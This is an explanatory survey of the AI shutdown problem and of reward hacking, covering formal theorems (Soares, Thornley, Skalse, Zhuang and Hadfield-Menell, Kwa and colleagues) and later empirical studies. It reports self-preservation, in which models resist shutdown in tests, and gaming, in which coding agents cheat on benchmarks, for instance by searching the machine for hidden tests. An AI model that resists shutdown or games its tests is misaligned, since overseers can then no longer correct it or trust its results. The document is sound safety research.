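*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the shutdown problem its standard form. In its model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed and do its normal job if it isn't. It should neither prevent a press nor cause one, and any new system it builds should also shut down after a press.

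The programmers can give the agent one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards it for shutting down after a button press. The size of that reward is hard to choose. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down after a press is worth *c*, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could lower that chance to 10%, but normal operation would then be worth only 9. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent interferes if *c* is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, with normal operation again reduced to 9, it would do so if *c* were above 10.25.

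The agent leaves the button alone between 7.75 and 10.25, but if interfering loses the agent 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. The value of normal operation also changes as the agent learns more. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that unexpectedly wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown than it did when its programmers chose *c*.

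Setting *c* too high could be as dangerous as setting it too low, because an agent that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless defend building agents that aim to be shut down. If such an agent escaped its operators' control, it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone, and its shutdown would warn developers that it had become capable of escaping. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the incentive to manipulate people is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues thought.

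Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method adjusts *c* automatically. After a press, the agent receives whatever utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. It then has no reason to give anything up to change the chance of a press, and Soares and colleagues proved that it does shut down when one comes. One of the two faults they found is that an agent writing the control software for construction machinery wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop after a press, because the compensation covers any loss. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this concern in its model by distinguishing an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and all its subagents have actually shut down.

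The other fault arises because the compensation depends on the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the expected utility without a press would rise to 10, and the agent would receive 10 as compensation on tails. It would get 10 either way, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still unsolved and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

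### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) replaces the assumption that an agent has a utility function with weaker conditions. An agent that never manipulates the shutdown button must violate at least one of these conditions, so researchers can use the theorems to guide their search for solutions.

| Theorem | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First | Transitivity, Better Chances, Backward Induction, Option Set Independence, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | An agent that prefers the button unpressed tries to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed tries to cause a press |
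| Second | Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness | If an agent has no preference between two options, improving or worsening either one creates a preference |
| Third | Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness, Transitivity, Patience | The agent will sometimes give up something early on to prevent or cause a later press |

In the First Theorem, the agent's choice affects only the chance that the button is pressed. Suppose that chance is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Under Backward Induction, the agent works out what would follow a press and what would follow no press, and treats each action as a gamble between the two. Under Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, it cares about what happens but not about whether it interfered. The condition on shifted lotteries extends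 this indifference to gambles.

The three actions are then the same gamble at different odds. Under Better Chances, the agent prefers higher odds of the result it likes more, so an agent that prefers to stay on tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Joining these comparisons requires Transitivity and Option Set Independence, the condition that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

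An agent that had no preference about the button would avoid this conclusion. Under Completeness, however, an agent with no preference between two options must be exactly indifferent, so a slight improvement to either option creates a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and the agent prefers more facts to fewer among short trajectories and among long ones. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 2, then by Transitivity it prefers a short one with 4 facts to that long one. If each trajectory can have 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, so it has a preference between the short and the long trajectory in at least 30 of the pairs.

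The First Theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering with shutdown, which would rarely be true. The Third Theorem covers cases where it does give something up. A useful agent should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts in the second step to finding 50 in the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down as soon as it has found 50 facts and doing nothing for one more step before shutting down, then it must prefer finding no facts in the first step and 101 in the second to finding 50 in the first and then shutting down. It would therefore give up 50 facts in the first step to delay shutdown by a step.

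The general proof compares a trajectory that continues with the same trajectory cut short. Under Pareto Indifference, we can describe each by how well the agent does at every step. If the agent prefers to continue, its patience means that it would also give up something now for a larger gain later, and it prefers that result to being cut short. It will therefore give something up to continue. If it prefers to be cut short, a similar argument shows that it will give something up for that, and if it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. The proof needs Completeness to rule out any other possibility. The more patient the agent is, the more it would give up, and patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

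These results don't establish how often an agent would gain more from interfering than it would lose. An agent that would give up 50 facts to avoid a shutdown will still leave the button alone if interfering means giving up 200. Thornley notes that developers could build impatient agents and try to ensure that they always lose more than they gain by interfering, but each reduction in patience would make the agents somewhat less useful.

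### An agent that someone has asked to stop

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request from an operator could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, so the agent may no longer expect better results from staying on. Second, an agent that cares about what people want may see a difference between tampering with a button after a request and tampering with it without one. Such an agent doesn't satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

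Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but doubts that developers could be sure the training had worked. An agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its aversion might be too weak when it has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but won't eat him. He argues that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

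This disagreement is about how training generalises, which a theorem about preferences can't settle. Thorstad's reply is convincing against anyone who treats the First Theorem as proof that dangerous agents will resist shutdown. But it relies on the agent caring to some degree about human preferences, and operators want an off switch mostly for agents whose values have turned out badly.

### Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

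The Second and Third Theorems both assume Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example of preferences that violate it. A customer may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, since pistachio would need the same number as both mint flavours, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. An agent with a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one would have no reason to give up anything to change how long it runs.

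Many people expect capable agents to maximise expected utility, and so think they can't have such gaps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Two are Completeness and Transitivity, and the other two concern gambles.

- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C.
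- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The cleaning robot that assigned 10 to a clean kitchen, 6 to a clean bedroom and 0 to no cleaning meets these conditions. For example, it meets Continuity because it values a 60% chance of a clean kitchen, and otherwise no cleaning, as much as a certain clean bedroom. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent has to meet the conditions. Coherence arguments try to show that separately, by arguing that any agent that violates a condition will lose something and get nothing in return.

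The argument for Completeness is a money pump. Call mint ice cream with chocolate chips A+, plain mint A and pistachio B. Suppose a customer prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. The customer may accept a trader's offer to swap A+ for B, and then another to swap B for A. The customer has then lost the chocolate chips for nothing and would pay to get them back, after which the trader could start again. A customer who settles each offer with a coin flip will make both swaps a quarter of the time. A customer with complete and transitive preferences can't lose this way, because one who is willing to swap A+ for B must think B at least as good as A+, and therefore better than A, and so would refuse the second swap.

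The customer can avoid the loss while keeping the gap by following a simple rule never to accept anything worse than an option already given up. After swapping A+ for B, the customer would refuse A. Thornley proposed such a rule in a 2023 essay and argued there that no theorem shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility must choose strategies worse than others open to them. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise argues that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney, whose own theorems assume expected utility maximisation, also doubts that penalising sure losses in training would remove every other kind of agent. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses the same question, and the forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes it as a complement to Thornley's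 approach.

Johan Gustafsson defends the money pump by arguing that it is irrational for preferences between two options to depend on the past. The rule breaks this requirement, because a customer who started with B might trade it for A, while one who gave up A+ to get B would not. Thornley answers that engineers don't need agents that are rational in this sense, only agents that can make a plan and stick to it, which is clearly possible.

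In 2023, John Wentworth and David Lorell made a better case for Completeness, one that doesn't need a cunning trader. Suppose a warehouse robot values speed and care but has no exchange rate between them. Half the time it can gain 10 units of speed for 1 unit of care, and the other half it can gain 10 units of care for 1 unit of speed. If it accepts only changes that improve both, it gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accept both trades, it gains 4.5 units of each on average. A robot that makes the best possible commitments across all its choices will act as though it had a fixed exchange rate, and so as though its preferences were complete.

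This argument shows that agents can often do better by filling gaps, but not that they must fill every gap. It also has little force against Thornley's proposal, because his agents have exchange rates between what they achieve in short trajectories and what they achieve in long ones. They just don't value the length itself. A greater risk to the proposal is that ordinary training rewards agents for getting more done, and agents that run longer usually get more done. Developers would therefore have to deliberately train agents to be neutral about length.

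### Training agents to be neutral about length

Thornley proposes that agents should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose an agent ends up caring only about making paperclips, though nobody intended this, and its operators want to shut it down. By resisting, it would lose one paperclip but make an early shutdown much less likely.

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Average |
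|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it, even though its goal is badly wrong.

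Thornley's proof needs several further conditions. The main one is that an agent with no preference between some results won't give anything up to change the odds of getting them, just as a customer who likes five flavours equally won't bribe the seller to rig a random choice between them. Resisting must also leave the agent worse off, however long it runs before shutdown. He thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting takes time away from the goal, but he gives exceptions. A paperclip factory might cover the only shutdown button. Or the agent might take its own survival after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting would then look better in the two-step case, and neutrality alone wouldn't prevent it. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because the agent would have reason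 to devote very few resources to resisting.

Neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Suppose one action adds $1 to a user's account now, and another adds $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. In Thornley's fuller version, the agent adds up each action's value across the possible trajectory lengths and ignores how likely each length is. The immediate dollar scores 1 + 1 and the investment scores 0 + 3, so the agent invests. But it would also invest if it had a 99% chance of shutting down first, unless developers had trained it in advance to give less weight to longer trajectories.

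The training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and prevents them from remembering their earlier choices, so their best strategy is to choose a length at random. Thorstad describes 2026 experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents moved around a small grid collecting coins. The agents learned to vary the length almost perfectly and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

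He also points out that neutral agents can be less useful. One game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if we make the coins it misses far more valuable. Thornley doesn't expect neutral agents in the wider world to choose at random like this, because there they can never completely rule out running for any given length of time. But they still wouldn't give up anything to keep running, even when their users wanted them to. Whether the training is worthwhile despite this drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

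### Uncertainty and ranked objectives

Another way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown is to make it unsure what its operators want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied this in their 2017 off-switch game. A robot aims to do what is best for its owner but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or defer to the owner, who either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

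Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows the plan's value and always chooses correctly, letting the owner decide is worth 6 on average, because the owner will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the off switch working.

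This result depends on the owner making good decisions. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot prefers to act on its own once *e* exceeds 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, it will act on its own once the owner errs more than 5% of the time. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. Later work on the game found that a robot with information its owner lacks may avoid shutdown even when the owner is perfectly rational.

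The uncertainty also has to be of the right kind. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain that satisfaction is what matters.

In 2026, Aran Nayebi gave conditions under which an agent meets all the demands of Soares and colleagues. He first proved that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee this in general, because the agent may be able to gain enough on its task to make up for a loss of safety. His solution uses five separate objectives, in order of priority: defer to people, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, have little impact beyond the task, and do the task. Each is bounded and weighted so that no gain on lower objectives can make up for a loss on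 a higher one. For instance, if everything below deference could add up to at most 4 points, a failure to defer would have to lose the agent more than 4.

Under these conditions, the best policy is corrigible however rational the human is. The guarantee extends over many steps and to new agents that the agent creates, and it holds even when neither the human nor the agent can see everything. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to those errors. In a formal model, this answers the question Soares and colleagues posed. But developers would still have to train a real system to have these five objectives, and Thornley's worry about aversions that are too narrow or too weak would apply to each objective. Nayebi treats whether this is practical with language models as an open empirical question.

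These approaches can also work together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown instructions as part of an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. The paper argues for combining uncertainty with incomplete preferences and with objectives that no amount of a lesser objective can outweigh.

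### What language models prefer and do

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had fewer cycles in their choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. This is some evidence that preferences become more transitive as models improve. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the preferences models express can change a great deal with the format of the question, so some of the apparent values may come from the test itself.

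The study is much weaker evidence about Completeness, because a model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't show that it has no preference. A model that picks each outcome half the time might be indifferent or might have a preferential gap. To tell which, researchers would have to improve one of the outcomes slightly and ask again. An indifferent model would reliably choose the improved outcome, while one with a gap might keep choosing at random. Even a clear result might not apply to choices about the model's own shutdown.

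Shutdown tests measure behaviour more directly. Thorstad reports a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models a way to verify that a shutdown request was genuine. The models' overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%.

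The large effect of instructions fits Thorstad's point that a request can change what an agent does. It fits less well with a fixed preference for staying on, which would lead an agent to resist whenever it could. But these tests mostly measure whether a model stops when told to, while the theorems are about whether an agent would influence the shutdown decision beforehand, so a model could do well on every test and still have the preferences that Thornley's theorems describe.

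## Theorems that imperfect reward functions can be exploited

An agent that always allows shutdown can still do the wrong job if its reward function captures only part of what its designers want. Designers usually have to train agents on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward, such as clicks, test results or the score from a reward model. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reward hacking, an agent raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course.

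Several theorems appear to show that no imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. In some, a proxy counts as misaligned with the designers' wishes if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference between them, while in others the loss has no limit.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one gets more proxy reward and the other gets more true reward. In symbols, with *J* for a policy's average total reward, there are policies π and π′ such that

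*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with more proxy reward never lowers the true reward. It can still be unhackable if two policies earn equal reward on one measure and different reward on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean kitchen, which the owner values equally, but it never gives a higher reward for a worse combination than for a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

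Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if agents can choose their actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility, but the theorem allows both. Neither kind of proxy helps a designer who can't specify the true reward, because the first can't teach an agent anything and the second is equivalent to the true reward.

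A case with three policies shows why randomness matters so much.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 10 |
| Coin toss between first and third | 1.0 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly. But it scores the coin toss above the second policy, by 5 to 1, although the coin toss has a lower true value. The same error occurs with any mixture that picks the third policy between 10% and 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first. How a mixture ranks depends on the size of the gaps between policies, and this proxy greatly exaggerates the gap between the second and the third. Proxy values of 0, 6 and 10 would rank every mixture correctly, because they are the true values multiplied by five.

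In a task with many steps, an agent needs memory to toss a coin once and stick with the result. Without memory, it has to toss again at every step, so in a hallway it would wander back and forth instead of walking to one end. The theorem covers agents without memory too. Total reward is a weighted sum of visits to states. Unless two sets of weights are proportional, some small change in the visits raises one total and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust all its probabilities can make that change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general version, which also covers agents with the right reward but a mistaken model of how the world works.

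### Which policies count

The critical assumption is that the policy set is unrestricted, or at least leaves some room to adjust the probabilities in every direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that the impossibility remains even if only nearly optimal policies are allowed, or only nearly deterministic ones. In the example, a policy that picks the third option 95% of the time and the first 5% has a proxy value of 9.5 and a true value of 1.9. Picking the third 94% of the time and the second 6% has a lower proxy value, 9.46, but a higher true value, 1.952. Choosing between these two policies by proxy value therefore loses only 0.052 in true value.

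The impossibility does not extend to finite lists of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any such list has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For the three policies without mixtures, proxy values of 0, 0 and 10 work, because they tie the first two policies and reverse no pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that ranks some pair wrongly. That pair must tie before its order reverses, and the proof stops at the tie and uses the reward there as the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line.

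A finite list can include every deterministic policy in a finite environment, but language models usually generate text partly at random. A computer can still store only finitely many versions of a model, so the positive result technically applies to them. But there are so many versions, and they differ so little, that a proxy would have to be almost exact to rank them all correctly. The proof shows that the impossibility depends on the policy set, but it starts from the true reward, which developers don't have, so it doesn't give them a safe proxy.

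The theorem's bigger limitation is that it proves only that the proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one. It doesn't show that training would move an agent from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss would be large. An agent that fully maximised the proxy in the table would choose the third policy, which is also the best under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no agent is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is stronger than the theorem supports. Their practical advice to check a trained policy before deploying it is sound even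 without that conclusion.

Tolerating small errors changes the result. If the proxy is never off by more than *d* at any step, switching to a policy with a higher proxy total over *H* steps can lower the true total by at most 2*dH*. With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a comparable limit for an agent that plans with a faulty world model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designers tolerate disagreements of up to 1 in total reward. If the model's predictions are off by at most one percentage point, the agent can safely plan about 11 steps ahead. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends this only to about 101 steps.

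Small errors can therefore do serious damage over long periods. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the proxy slightly rewards a stepping stone to the real goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000, but after reaching it the agent has to wait about 10,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 for each step at the stepping stone, the agent gets far more reward by staying there and never goes on to the goal. The example shows that slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often such confusion would lead to disaster.

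*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under an existing base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a worse result than the base policy. The proxy in the table passes this test for any base policy, because optimising it leads to the best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, correcting a proxy with feedback rules out hacking in this sense. So although the earlier theorem seems to rule out every imperfect proxy, positive results are possible when optimisation only has to do no worse than the base policy.

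### What the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result about the size of the loss. In their model, people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a proxy omits at least one of them. A robot improves the proxy for as long as it can.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The proxy rewards only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until diversity and well-being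 fall to 0 and the other two reach about 7.1, for a total of 14.1.

The loss stops there because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0 in this version. Suppose instead that well-being has no floor, and that the first unit of revenue reduces well-being by 0.1, the second by 0.2, the third by 0.3 and so on. Ten units of revenue then produce a net gain of 4.5, a hundred a net loss of 405, and a thousand a net loss of 49,050.

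Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave exact conditions for this to happen with every incomplete proxy. Moving the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns or increasingly steep trade-offs can produce the first condition. That condition fails if each unit of revenue reduces well-being by half a unit, because more revenue then always raises the total.

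The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops and that nobody changes its proxy. Stopping the recommendation system when all the attributes are at 5 would give the best possible result, even though the proxy is still incomplete. The robot could also hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the list of omitted attributes may be long and partly unknown.

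Designers can also update the proxy. At the start of the example, shifting a little attention from well-being to revenue gains much more revenue than it loses in well-being, so rewarding revenue makes sense. Once revenue has passed 5, they should reward diversity and well-being instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such updates can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from turning it off immediately. Updating the proxy while holding the omitted attributes constant leads to the best possible state.

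Developers stop training, revise their rewards and fix faulty tests, so the assumption that the proxy never changes is unrealistic. But updating the proxy works only if they notice what is getting worse. In the example, the designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure, and the same difficulty would make it hard to tell when to change the proxy.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

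Developers who train language models with RLHF already limit how far they optimise against the reward model by subtracting from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all answers *x*, where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the original does. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Developers hope the reward model will be accurate enough for answers like those the original model gives.

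Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows, as with returns on financial markets. Suppose the original model's answers score above *x* with probability 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, for any *x* of at least 1, so the average score is 2. A new model behaves the same way but gives answers with extreme scores more often.

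| Extreme means a score above | Original model gives such answers | New model gives them | New average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in a million | 1 time in 100 | about 22 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in a trillion | 1 time in 100,000 | about 22 | 0.00015 |

The more extreme the answers' scores, the less often the new model has to give those answers, so the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, the new model is hardly better than the original despite its higher score. This method doesn't work when the reward is light-tailed. For example, if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 can raise the average by only about 0.4, and raising it by 20 requires a divergence of 200.

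Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality to any level. For example, if both are normal with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. If the error has four times the variance, the share is a fifth.

Independence between the error and true quality is essential here. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large errors, in both directions, on ordinary ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest-scoring answers are mostly ordinary ones with large errors, so selecting ever more strongly for the score brings true quality back to the average.

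To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but a better search might find more extreme scores, and the models are small by current standards.

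Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome, however, because in practice errors seem to depend on quality. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising too far against small reward models lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested therefore don't seem to meet the assumptions of either the catastrophic result or the reassuring one.

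The catastrophic result also proves only that such policies exist. They are one family among many with high scores, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, possibly with real gains in quality. Capping the reward prevents the problem but can create another. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

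Later theory covers the cases between the two extremes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes them by how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true goal's. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and can then become harmful. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalises making very rare answers common more heavily. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the penalty would be about 4.6 for both rows of the table, so moving further into the tail would no longer reduce the penalty for the trick. The paper proves that such a penalty stops the score from being inflated without limit for a class of heavy tails thinner than the one in the table. This limits how misleading the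 score can become, but doesn't ensure that the answers are good.

### Two theorems with "inevitability" in their names

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which covers methods with a single setting for how strongly they optimise the proxy. Under the theorem's conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases. The true reward could therefore rise and then fall, but it could also keep rising, in which case no hacking occurs. The theorem does give a reason to look for a single best setting.

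*The Compliance Gap* (2026) has an "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability" theorem about models that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. It assumes that the reward depends only on the text a model writes, while users care only about what the model does. Training that rewards helpful-sounding text then produces, on average, more promises than compliance. The assumption about reward is plausible for a chatbot whose raters never see its actions. But developers also train coding agents on whether their code passes tests. That reward depends on what the agents did, so the assumption doesn't hold for them, although passing tests is also only a proxy for good work.

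### How often models exploit their tests

Coding agents are good subjects for measuring reward hacking because they can pass a test without solving the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents that looked for the solution in a project's history and, when it wasn't there, searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5% of the tasks, so its low rate isn't explained by failure to complete them. But *SpecBench* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 84.0% for the same model on Kernel-Bench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips. The benchmarks count different things, but a gap this large suggests that the task matters at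 least as much as the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 games, likewise found that a model's hacking rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another.

The hacking rate is also a poor measure of the loss. On Kernel-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often than the other models, 70.5% of the time, but had the largest average gap between its proxy score and its real performance. The gap widened as agents took more steps, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An intervention called retrospection lowered the hacking rate on Kernel-Bench from 78.5% to 59.1% in its best version, but the same version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems.

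Agents cheat more readily when honest work can't succeed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. Cheating was the only way to pass these problems, so we should expect much lower rates in ordinary work.

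Hacking can still distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At least 16% of agents' successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

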